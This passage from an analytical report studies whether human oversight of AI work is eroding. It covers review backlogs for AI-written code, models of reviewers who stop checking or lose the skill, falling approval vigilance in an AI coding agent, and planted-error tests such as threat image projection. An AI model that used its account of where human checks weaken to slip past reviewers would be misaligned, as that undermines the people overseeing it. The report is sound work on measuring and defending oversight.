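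Whether a real team resembles the version with a fold depends on b and on whether reviewers keep working normally under pressure. In the model they do, so it leaves out any loss of the habit or skill of checking. Everyone in the model also knows the size of the backlog, which more than doubles as new errors rise from 50 to 62 a day and would itself be a useful warning. Real reviewers can count the work waiting for them, but not the errors they have missed.

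### How long AI-written code waits for review

Software teams offer the best data on review load because their tools record when someone proposes a change (a pull request), when a colleague reviews it and when it is merged into the shared code. Four sets of records from 2025 and 2026 show how review times change when AI writes more of the code.

The most detailed evidence comes from one company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared changes labelled as AI-written with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the size of the change.

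*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied public projects instead. It covered 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents. It compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

The other two come from companies that sell tools for measuring engineering work. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives results from over 10,000 developers in 2025 and 22,000 in 2026. Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* that the 2026 figures describe what happened as teams moved from low to high AI use. LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* draws on 4,800 teams, and Larridin reports LinearB's figures for how long changes waited for a reviewer.

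| Source | What was timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | First human review until the change is merged or closed | About 20% longer for AI-written changes |
| Yu and colleagues | Opening of the change until a review | Median rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours |
| Faros | Time in review | Median up 91% in the 2025 data and 441% in the 2026 data |
| LinearB | Wait until a reviewer picks up the change | 1,055 minutes for changes by AI agents, 201 for unassisted ones |

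All four measure the latency of single items, not recovery time.

The gaps differ so much in size partly because they come from different comparisons. LinearB's fivefold gap compares AI agents' changes with changes made without AI, which may also differ in author, project and size. He and colleagues held author, month and size constant and found that AI-written changes waited only about 15% longer for their first human review. The larger figure may describe what a team experiences, but much of it may have causes other than overloaded reviewers.

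The two Faros figures come from different groups of developers, so they don't show a trend from one year to the next. Osmani also reports that median review time in the 2026 data rose more than fivefold while the average only roughly doubled, which could happen if quick reviews became much slower and the slowest changed less. Developers in the 2026 data merged only 16% more changes each, but a small increase in work can cause much longer delays when reviewers are already near capacity. In the model without feedback, raising new errors by 16%, from 83 a day to 96.4, multiplies latency almost fivefold. Larger changes or less eager reviewers could have the same effect, and the figures aren't enough to distinguish between these causes.

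In the public projects, the rise to 13.5 hours probably happened more because changes waited for review than because reviewers spent longer reading them. Reviewers wrote fewer and shorter comments, and Yu and colleagues suggest that people built up backlogs or put off routine AI changes. The method could also account for part of the rise. It measures time from when a change is opened, so a second review of an old change counts as slow even if the reviewer responded at once.

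### A reviewed change is not a corrected error

These figures measure how long changes wait, whether or not they contain errors. If a reviewer approves a faulty change, the error remains after the review ends. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of errors after 2 days, and users find the other 20% after 100 days. Average error latency is then about 22 days, although every review took 2 days. Approving changes without reading them would shorten review time but increase error latency.

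Something like this may have happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that automated reviewers covered rose from 19% to about 84%.

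If the automated reviewers catch errors well, they raise c and the team is safer than the human figures suggest. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and people who submitted AI-written changes did not open unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. These coarse measures miss defects found later or fixed by someone else, so they cannot show that b is small. In the 2026 Faros data, by contrast, incidents per merged change more than tripled, and the number of changes merged without review rose 31%. That is consistent with more errors escaping, but it does not show whether old errors were producing new ones.

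Automation has not clearly relieved the human reviewers either. In a survey at a large multinational company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlation between adopting AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews. The teams that struggle most may also be the first to adopt it, which would hide any benefit.

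### Recovery after failed releases

The best-known measure with "recovery" in its name comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that surveys software teams. Nearly 5,000 people answered the survey for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) between 13 June and 21 July 2025. One question was how long it generally takes to restore service after a release causes an outage or impairs the service and needs fixing.

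| Time to restore service | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Less than one hour | 21.3% |
| Less than one day | 35.3% |
| One day to one week | 28% |
| One week to one month | 9.4% |
| One to six months | 4.9% |
| More than six months | 1% |

The time to restore service measures how quickly the software recovers from a disturbance. As a measure of the people overseeing the software, it is much closer to the latency of a single error, and an unusual one, because an outage is obvious and goes to the front of the queue. A team could restore service within an hour every time while hundreds of less obvious errors waited. Restoring service may not even correct the error, since the question's definition includes a rollback, which only brings back the previous version. The answers are also too coarse to reveal gradual slowing. A team whose typical time rose from 2 hours to 14 would give the same answer.

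DORA's estimates of AI's effect don't isolate recovery time. Its 2024 survey linked greater use of AI to slower and less stable software delivery. In 2025, greater AI use was linked to faster delivery but still to more instability, meaning more releases that failed or existed only to repair earlier ones. DORA had moved recovery time from its stability measures to its speed measures in 2024, after finding that the share of failed releases did not fit well with its other measures (RedMonk, 2025). The 2025 estimate for speed therefore combines recovery time with how often teams release and how quickly a finished change reaches users. Teams that released more often but recovered more slowly could still score as faster.

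*The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests, uses logged times instead of survey answers. It analysed more than 28 million runs from September 2025. After a failed run, the typical team took 72 minutes to get a passing one, 13% longer than a year earlier. The time rose by 25%, to nearly 80 minutes, on the separate copies of the code where developers try out new work, but fell slightly, to 59 minutes, on the main copy. These times also measure latency, and they cover only errors that an automated test has already caught.

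By August 2026 these repair times were improving, according to Confident Commit, CircleCI's newsletter, which drew on 22 million further runs. But unfinished work appeared to be growing. Activity on the trial copies had increased by 40% since the first quarter, compared with 17% on the main copy. Repairs can be quick while unfinished work piles up, because repair times don't include work that is merely waiting. By Little's law, a team that finishes 10 changes a week with 20 in progress takes two weeks on average to finish each one. With 40 in progress and the same weekly output, each takes four weeks, however quickly the team repairs a failed test.

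### The nearest figure to a recovery time

He and colleagues also tracked the slowest tenth of merged changes month by month. Before the surge in AI-written code, 90% of merged changes that received a written human comment took less than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours in 2025 and was still around 73 hours in 2026. This series comes closer to a recovery time than anything else in these sources because it follows a queue through a period of stress and part of its recovery.

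It is still a series of latencies. Latency did not return to 63 hours, but the extra load never went away, so this does not show that the team had become slow to recover. In the model without feedback, a permanent rise from 80 to 90 new errors a day doubles latency from 2.5 days to 5, and latency stays there even though the team is stable. The mix of changes also shifted. Reviewers commented on a much smaller share of changes in 2026, and the ones they commented on may have been harder.

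Across all merged changes, the same measure peaked near 66 hours and then fell through early 2026. More changes were bypassing careful human review during the fall, but someone watching only that number would have thought the review process had recovered.

Companies could estimate a review queue's recovery time from records they already keep. After a temporary surge, such as a holiday backlog, they could count the changes awaiting review each day and see how long the excess takes to shrink. Repeating this after later surges would show whether the queue was recovering more slowly. The usual dashboards don't measure this. GitHub's *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API* (2026), for example, announces two measures, the median time from opening a change to its first review and the number of reviews before it is merged. Even a well-measured queue would include only work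 that people know is waiting, so it would miss errors in changes they have already approved.

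## Two models of people who stop checking AI

The backlog model assumed that reviewers keep checking the same way no matter how much AI work arrives. But they might check less because their colleagues have stopped or because they have lost the skill. Two papers from 2026 model these possibilities, and both sets of equations have a tipping point. It is much less clear whether real people would reach one, or whether they would first recover more slowly from small disturbances.

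### Copying colleagues who skip the check

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates people who, on each of a series of tasks, can work alone, accept an AI answer unchecked, or use AI and verify the answer. They compare the payoffs they expect from each option, where a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of checking is subtracted. They learn from experience how good the AI is, but they find out whether an answer was right only if they verify it, and unchecked use leads them to overestimate the AI. Skipping the check also becomes more attractive as more colleagues skip it.

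Biswas reduces this to a choice between using AI unchecked and being careful. In equilibrium

u = σ(θ(su − c))

where u is the share of people using AI unchecked, s is the strength of peer influence, c is the advantage of being careful, and θ is how sharply people respond to a difference in payoff. Here σ is the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), not the size of a disturbance. With θ = 10, a payoff advantage of 0.1 for skipping the check leads 73% of people to skip it, and an advantage of 0.3 leads 95% to.

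An equilibrium is a share u at which the right-hand side of the equation equals u. Plotted against u, the right-hand side is an S-curve whose steepest slope is θs/4. If that slope is below 1, the curve meets the line where the two sides are equal only once. A fold therefore requires θs above 4. If the advantage of care is also in the right range, the curve meets the line three times, at a careful state, a careless state and an unstable state between them.

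In an example calculated for this reference, θ = 10 and s = 0.6, and both stable states exist while c is between 0.2585 and 0.3415. If care becomes less worthwhile, perhaps because the AI makes fewer mistakes, c falls. At 0.2585 the careful state vanishes, and the share of people using AI unchecked jumps from 21% to 96%. People return to the careful state only if c rises above 0.3415, so there is hysteresis.

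In a busy week, a few extra people might skip their checks. If people respond to what their colleagues did in the previous round, a small disturbance like this shrinks each round by the factor θs × u(1 − u).

| Advantage of care, c | Share using AI unchecked | Share of a disturbance left after one round | Recovery time (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3.6% | 21% | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | 7.1% | 39% | 1.1 |
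| 0.27 | 12% | 65% | 2.3 |
| 0.26 | 18% | 87% | 7.1 |
| 0.2585 | 21% | 100% | infinite |

This is critical slowing down, but over most of the range, measuring recovery time adds little to simply counting unchecked use. As c falls from 0.35 to 0.27, both increase by a factor of about 3.5. They diverge only between 0.27 and 0.26, where recovery time triples while unchecked use rises by less than half.

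A small team would probably tip before then by chance. At c = 0.26 the unstable state is at 25%, so a team of 20 would pass it if only about two more people than usual skipped their checks. That would happen often if each person decided independently.

### Varied people stop gradually

In the full simulation, checking declined smoothly instead. Biswas gave 400 simulated people hard tasks, a poor AI, and different abilities and checking skills. As peer influence rose from 0 to 0.6, the share who verified fell from 29% to 0.2%. At every level of peer influence, populations that started with low trust in AI ended in the same state as those that started with high trust, even at θ = 30, where θs reaches 18. Biswas therefore expects checking to erode gradually in practice, which would be less dramatic than a sudden collapse and harder to notice.

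One reason is that people differ. Some stop checking at the first sign that others have, and some hardly ever stop, so they don't all stop at once. By a rough calculation for the two-option model with s = 0.6, the fold disappears if the advantage of care varies between people with a standard deviation above about 0.18 at θ = 10, or about 0.23 at θ = 30. Biswas also points to chance in a finite population and to changes in c as people learn.

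The result is weaker evidence about careful teams than it seems, because the simulated population was probably never careful. Biswas measures overreliance by weighting each unchecked answer by how wrong it was. This measure rose from 0.30 without peer influence to 0.52 at the strongest influence, when hardly anyone verified. If nearly everyone was using AI unchecked by then, about 58% (0.30/0.52) were already doing so without peer influence. In the two-option model, a majority like that means c is below zero, where no fold exists. A fairer test would start with a population that usually checks, take it past the point of collapse, and then restore the original conditions.

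For a population like the simulated one, measuring how quickly people recover from a disturbance would give no warning. In the two-option formula with 58% unchecked at the start, at most about 21% of a disturbance remains after one round, and only 1% remains at s = 0.6. People return quickly to their usual behaviour, but that behaviour includes less and less checking. The full simulation also has slower changes in trust, which the formula ignores. Even so, the share of answers that people verify is the obvious thing to monitor.

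Biswas also tried three remedies at a peer influence of 0.3, where only 4% verified. Making checking easier raised this to 12%, and weakening the influence of colleagues who skip checks raised it to 17%. Letting people see colleagues who do verify raised it to 100%, but Biswas set this influence at 1.0, more than three times the influence of colleagues who skip checks. These were separate runs, so they show how to prevent the loss of checking, not how to reverse it.

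### Losing the skill

People who have stopped checking out of habit can start again tomorrow, provided that they still know how. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model the loss of that ability with two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

H is human skill and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first equation, people learn at a rate α from the work they still do themselves, and forget at a rate β in proportion to what they delegate. The small constant ε lets someone with no skill begin to learn. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability K exceeds their own skill, and γ is how readily they do so. The δ term represents pressure from others who delegate.

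For any K below 1, the model has two stable states. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing, and in the other they have no skill and delegate everything. As K approaches 1, the unstable state between them meets the skilled state, which then loses its stability. This is a transcritical bifurcation, as in the bee model, but here the population falls all the way to dependence instead of dwindling gradually.

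Near the skilled state, a little delegation d fades according to dd/dt = −γ(1 − K)d, so its recovery time is 1/(γ(1 − K)). Lost skill regrows with a recovery time of 1/(α(1 + ε)), whatever K is. With Park and colleagues' baseline values, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, these compare as follows with the skill remaining at the end of their simulations:

| AI capability, K | Recovery time of delegation (steps) | Recovery time of skill (steps) | Skill at the end |
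|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 20 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 13 | 20 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 20 | 0.045 |

The simulations followed 100 people for 200 steps, with 50 runs at each level of K. Skill collapsed near K = 0.85, well below the bifurcation at K = 1. At that level, delegation took little more than three times as long to recover as it did at K = 0.5. Park and colleagues attribute the early collapse to random shocks that push people out of the skilled state while it is still stable.

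The starting point explains at least as much. The runs begin with skill at about 0.8 and delegation at about 0.1. At K = 0.85, the equations as printed lead from there to dependence even without random shocks. A supplementary diagram in the same paper shows that a population starting with skill at 0.95 and delegation at 0.02 keeps nearly all its skill at every K below 1. The threshold of 0.85 therefore depends partly on how skilled people are when the AI arrives. A population that starts outside the basin of the skilled state is never recovering towards that state, so there is no recovery whose slowing could serve as a warning.

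In the model by Park and colleagues, the share of work that people delegate would show critical slowing down earlier than the measures of human skill that the researchers suggest watching. Skill takes about 20 steps to recover at every K, and delegation recovers faster than that until K reaches about 0.9. By then, the simulated population has already lost most of its skill. Companies can also usually count how much work people delegate.

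The paper also overstates how permanent the loss is. According to the paper, if AI disappeared, people with no skill would need roughly 2,000 steps to regain half of it. Solving the equation gives about 92, because learning speeds up as soon as some skill returns. The dependence does persist while AI remains available. The dependent state is stable at every K, so making the AI less capable would not end it.

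Another model of lost skill does have a fold. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems, z, with an equation that becomes, for one set of values,

dz/dt = 4sz²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

where s is now how much people still explore and diagnose for themselves. The skilled state vanishes when s falls below 0.5. Between s = 0.85 and 0.51, z falls from 0.95 to 0.60 while recovery becomes about 12 times slower, so slowing would be a useful warning here. But the fold depends on z being squared, which makes a weak skill disproportionately hard to rebuild. Battu defends this by arguing that rebuilding takes mentors and established routines. With an exponent below 1 in place of the square, the same model has no collapse.

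### What the skill model was fitted to

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate β from four earlier studies, using

β = −ln(1 − loss)/time

| Skill | Loss | Time | Forgetting rate, β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam performance after using GPT-4 | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Finding growths in colonoscopies | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Spatial memory among GPS users | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
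| Pilots' awareness of their situation | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

The formula has one adjustable number and is fitted to one measurement, so it would fit any measurement perfectly. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and say that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold.

Some of the decay rates are doubtful too. The students scored 17% lower than students who had not used GPT-4, so they may have learned less rather than forgotten anything. The 30% loss of spatial memory comes from a correlation of −0.68 with GPS use, but a correlation alone doesn't give the size of a decline. Among the pilots, 38% failed certain tasks, which the paper treats as a 38% loss of skill in the average pilot. None of the four studies measured how well people check AI output.

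The colonoscopy figure comes from a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in season or patient mix could also explain the fall.

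*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of procedures in the three phases. The less experienced doctors found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and after adjusting for differences between patients, their rates in the first and last phases were almost the same.

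The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures when they were studied, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone, which would count against a permanent collapse. But the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Neither study reports how quickly performance returned after AI was removed, which would directly measure recovery time.

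Park and colleagues' largest dataset is mathematics scores from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They measured delegation by each country's internet use and explained 94.6% of the variation in scores with three parameters. But they fitted only the skill equation and took delegation from the data. The tipping point arises because skill and delegation affect each other, so this fit cannot test whether it exists.

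The skill model, counted as having three parameters, fit the scores less closely than simple exponential and straight-line models with 16 and 30. It did better only on BIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters and where lower is better. Its BIC was 521, against 547 for the exponential model and 541 for the straight-line model. But the skill model also needs a starting score for each of the 15 countries, and these are apparently not among the three parameters. Counting them would raise its BIC to about 590, the worst of the three.

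The scores end before most students had AI chatbots. The OECD (2026) reports that by 2025, 46% of students in OECD countries were using chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, and that the average mathematics score that year was the lowest since the tests began. The low score is consistent with a loss of skill, but the decline started long before chatbots, and some countries improved. Bianet reports that Türkiye, which is in Park and colleagues' panel, gained nine points in mathematics between 2022 and 2025.

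To check whether K has passed 0.85, Park and colleagues estimated it by dividing AI scores by expert human scores on four tests: general knowledge, short programming problems, and the American medical and bar exams. The average was 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025. GPT-4's bar exam result is disputed, and that alone is enough to lower its average to 0.83, below the threshold.

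These tests are now too easy to be informative. The ratio cannot exceed 1, so it hardly differs between GPT-4.1 and the much stronger models that followed. This makes recovery time hard to predict, because it depends on 1 − K. Recovery takes 50 steps at K = 0.96 and 100 at K = 0.98, and such an average is too uncertain to tell those two values of K apart. Exam scores also don't show how much of a person's daily work an AI can take over.

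### Erosion and sudden decisions

Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, show how some people's checking has changed. At the beginning of 2026, it asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 past sessions did so in over 40%. This gradual rise doesn't necessarily mean less oversight, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. People who checked less may also have been more likely to keep using the product, which could explain some of the rise.

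Human approval can become a weaker safeguard even when people keep giving it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests. In a test with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Neither model covers this decline. It happened within one session, too quickly for the slow loss of skill in Park and colleagues' model, and it does not depend on people copying their coworkers, as the other model does.

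From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans used an automated check by default instead of asking the user, unless the user had already chosen another setting. Anthropic made the switch because the automated check had blocked more dangerous commands in its tests. A change like this can remove most human approvals in a day. It results from a decision rather than a gradual loss of stability, so we would not expect slow recovery to precede it.

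A graph of approvals over time could therefore show a slow decline followed by a sharp drop, which looks like a system passing a fold. A company could test this by bringing back the old approval requests for a randomly chosen group of users. If those users soon checked as carefully as before, there would be no sign of hysteresis. If they kept approving everything, there might be a second stable state, or they might have learned to trust the agent.

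Regular work without AI would help test the skill model. In Park and colleagues' simulations at K = 0.9, one AI-free day in five left people with a skill of 0.31 instead of 0.16. Such days would also let an employer measure unaided skill repeatedly and see how fast it recovers after a long period of heavy AI use.

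## Planting known errors to test human checkers

Most records of an error begin when somebody notices it, so they do not show how long it went unnoticed. A wrong figure in an AI-written report may have been there for a day or a year, and if nobody finds it, it is never recorded. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, describe the same difficulty for people who search luggage scans or medical images, who cannot know when or how often they have missed something.

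A failing team can look good because it misses errors. Suppose reviewers correct 60 easy errors after 1 day each and 40 hard ones after 10 days each, an average of 4.6 days. If they stop finding the hard ones, the recorded average drops to 1 day. Recent months also look better than they were, because the only errors known so far from those months are the ones people found quickly.

A planted error avoids both problems. The person who plants it knows when it went in and how serious it is, much as the researchers in Mauritania knew when they had cleared each plot of seagrass and how large the plot was. An error that nobody has found is also a result, but it has no latency to average yet, so it is safer to report the share of errors corrected within a fixed time, such as a week.

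### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Many airports plant fake threats every day to test their screeners, the security officers who inspect X-ray scans of passengers' bags. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into 1–4% of the scans. Screeners press a button when they see something suspicious. If the threat was fictional, they immediately get a message telling them so, then inspect the scan again without it.

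To find how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. A reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, required 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last. The number rose because by then most screeners scored well and differed less. A reliability of 0.9 would have required 357 to 728 images, but the average screener saw 345 in six months.

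Tracking a team's overall detection rate takes fewer planted errors per person than tracking each member's rate. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 180 planted errors before the fall and 180 after it, or nine per person in each period for a team of 20.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited objects through the checkpoint. Screeners who detected more planted images also did better in these tests. A score one standard deviation above average was associated with 1.46 times the odds of finding the object, which would raise a typical chance of 79% to about 85%. But the planted images were easier to detect. Screeners detected about 90% of them by the end of the study, but found only 79% of the real objects over the four years. An estimate based on the planted images would therefore have predicted about half as many misses as there were in the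 covert tests. Scores on planted errors are better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real errors get through.

### Rare errors and busy checkers

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target, but had no clear effect on their ability to tell targets from harmless objects. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in willingness, so the true shift is probably smaller than the average.

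Planting errors makes them more common, which changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested an extreme version, adding enough images with a target to raise their share from 4% to 44%. With simulated tumours, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with a target from those without one stayed about the same. With letters instead of tumours, people also took longer to decide that no target was present, 23 seconds instead of 14.

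A rising detection rate may therefore mean only that checkers are flagging more of everything. The airport systems in these studies could not count false alarms properly, so their detection rates cannot rule this out. A test of people who review AI work should also measure how much correct work they reject.

In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), which covers 642,035 planted images, detection fell the longer screeners worked without a break, and fell faster when they had more bags to inspect. The effect was small compared with the differences between screeners. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) cites a larger effect at another airport, where detection dropped from 94% to 87% within half an hour when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute.

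In a four-month trial, busy baggage screeners sped up and missed more threats as a session went on. Latscha's larger dataset shows the same pattern, so the opposite sign on the trial's published coefficient for load and time combined is probably a misprint. Anyone watching only the speed of decisions would have thought the screeners were improving. They had at most 20 seconds per bag, so planted images mostly measure whether people catch a threat. Errors in AI work can go unnoticed for weeks, so how long checkers take to find them also matters.

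### Estimating what nobody has found

Software testers have used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. The practice came from SAGE, an American air-defence network that used it to keep radar operators alert. *Software Quality* credits the statistical version to Harlan Mills of IBM, who described it in 1972. One tester adds known faults to a program, and the others find as many faults as they can.

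Suppose checkers find 40 of 50 planted faults, or 80%, along with 100 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the 100 real faults are also 80% of the total, so there are 100/0.8 = 125 real faults and 25 remain hidden. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, group this method with capture-recapture methods. Ecologists use capture-recapture to count fish by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked.

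Testers miss some of the planted faults too, and someone has to remove them afterward. In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. That implies 300 real faults, so 81 remain in the program, along with 27 planted ones.

The number of hidden faults is much less certain than the total. Testers who find 40 of 50 planted faults could have a true detection rate from about 67% to 89%. The real total could be between 113 and 149, with 13 to 49 still hidden. Planting more faults narrows this range, but it does not correct the estimate if real faults are harder to find than planted ones. If testers find 80% of the planted faults but only half of the real ones, 100 real faults remain hidden, not 25. The covert tests at the airport suggest that the estimate of hidden faults will often be too low.

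### Nurses with a misleading AI

People who review AI work usually see the AI's answer before forming their own, and a wrong answer can mislead them about things they would otherwise have judged correctly. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases, with vital signs and laboratory results on screen. The four conditions were no AI help, an AI estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both. Participants rated their concern about each patient on a ten-point scale. Ideal ratings were high for patients who had an emergency and low for those who did not.

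Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53–67% better with AI than without it when its estimates were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. The article doesn't define the scale behind these percentages, so they don't show how many patients the participants misjudged. Adding notes to the AI's estimate made little difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the estimate.

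The AI did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily on their own, and participants who saw its misleading estimates got those cases wrong too. Testing the nurses without AI would have missed this weakness, so regular days without AI cannot replace planted errors. To be a fair test, a planted error has to appear where the AI's own errors would, with the usual confidence score and explanation.

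Most of the participants were undergraduates, and no real patient depended on their ratings. The published results show how far wrong advice shifted people's judgement, but not how long they would have taken to notice and correct the error.

### One error or a burst

A single planted error measures error latency, but it is too small to disturb a team, so it cannot show how quickly the team recovers. Measuring recovery requires a burst of extra errors or extra work large enough to clearly raise the backlog, then regular estimates of the backlog until it returns to normal.

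None of the three practices does this. Software testers come closest, since they may plant 100 faults at once, but they track only how many of those faults are found. In the backlog model, if a tester plants 100 extra errors overnight for the team that receives 62 new errors a day, reviewers correct about 92 of the planted errors within a week, but the backlog is still about 87 above normal. Real errors waited while reviewers corrected the planted ones, and led to new errors. A tester who tracked only the planted errors would wrongly think the team had almost recovered.

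The tester therefore has to estimate the whole backlog, including errors that nobody has noticed. The tester can calculate this estimate from error seeding, but it will be uncertain.

### Waiting for disturbances or creating them

Watching the natural fluctuations of the backlog would be safer than creating a burst, but it takes far more data. Suppose recovery time doubles from 2 days to 4. The autocorrelation of daily counts then rises from exp(−1/2) = 0.61 to exp(−1/4) = 0.78, a difference of 0.17. When someone estimates an autocorrelation α from n readings, its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about

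√((1 − α²)/n)

The standard error of the difference between two periods is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is about 1.01/√n. The last column of the table assumes a test that raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed.

| Daily readings in each period | Difference, in standard errors | Chance of detecting the slowing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.9 | 24% |
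| 100 | 1.7 | 52% |
| 250 | 2.7 | 85% |

A month of readings before and a month after would usually be too few to detect a doubling of recovery time. At one count per working day, collecting 250 readings before and 250 after takes about two years, during which the staff, the AI tools and the type of work must stay much the same. The comparison also assumes that someone can count the backlog exactly.

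A burst provides the same information much faster. The estimate of α is the slope of a line that predicts each day's deviation from the previous day's, and large deviations determine that slope most precisely. If σ is the typical size of one day's random disturbance, an ordinary reading contributes σ²/(1 − α²) to the sum of squares that determines the precision. A burst of size Bσ contributes a total of B²σ²/(1 − α²) as it dies away, so it provides about as much information as B² ordinary readings. One burst of 15σ, followed for ten days, provides as much as about 235 ordinary readings. With one such burst in each period, the difference would be 2.6 standard errors, almost as many as after two years of watching.

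A burst this large could tip a team that is already close to collapse. In the backlog model with 62 new errors a day, σ is about 12 if each error arises and is corrected independently of the others. A burst of 15σ is then about 180 errors, and 160 are enough to tip that team. Four bursts half as large give about as much information with less risk, if the backlog returns to normal in between. The tester should also keep a list of the planted errors so that somebody can withdraw them if the backlog keeps growing. Giving reviewers extra work that contains no errors is safer still, though it takes up their time while real errors wait.

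A burst of planted errors may also make the team look healthier than it is. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that airport officers who inspected five sets of bags spotted more threats in the fourth set, where threats were common, and that the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again. Chen and Howe say that such effects wear off within a few dozen images. Reviewers who have just found a run of planted errors may also check more carefully for a while, which would shorten the measured recovery time.

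### Fake-looking errors and errors that escape

Planted errors often look fake. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images with planted threats from their own airport. They judged 34% unrealistic in some way, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. They judged images unrealistic much more often when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

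Screeners who learn to recognise these oddities can score well and still miss real weapons. They have a reason to learn them, because European rules require extra training for anyone who scores too low, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied in 2025, detection of planted images rose over four years. The researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images before, because the airport was sure only that it replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Familiarity with the images could hide a real decline in screeners' ability to detect weapons.

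For AI work, errors that the AI made in the past would be more convincing than invented ones. But somebody has already found those errors, so they are probably easier to find than the ones still hidden.

A fictional bomb exists only on a screen, and the screener looks at the real bag again afterwards, but a mistake planted in a contract or a program is real until someone removes it. Testers can forget to remove it or break something else in the process, and if an AI system has already copied the mistake into other documents, removing the original is not enough. The safest rule is to hold the work back until testers have removed the error. Testers can therefore use planted errors to measure how long errors last during review, but not how long they last after escaping it, because nobody can responsibly leave a planted error in finished work for months to see whether a customer notices.

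## Could slower error correction warn that oversight of AI is failing?

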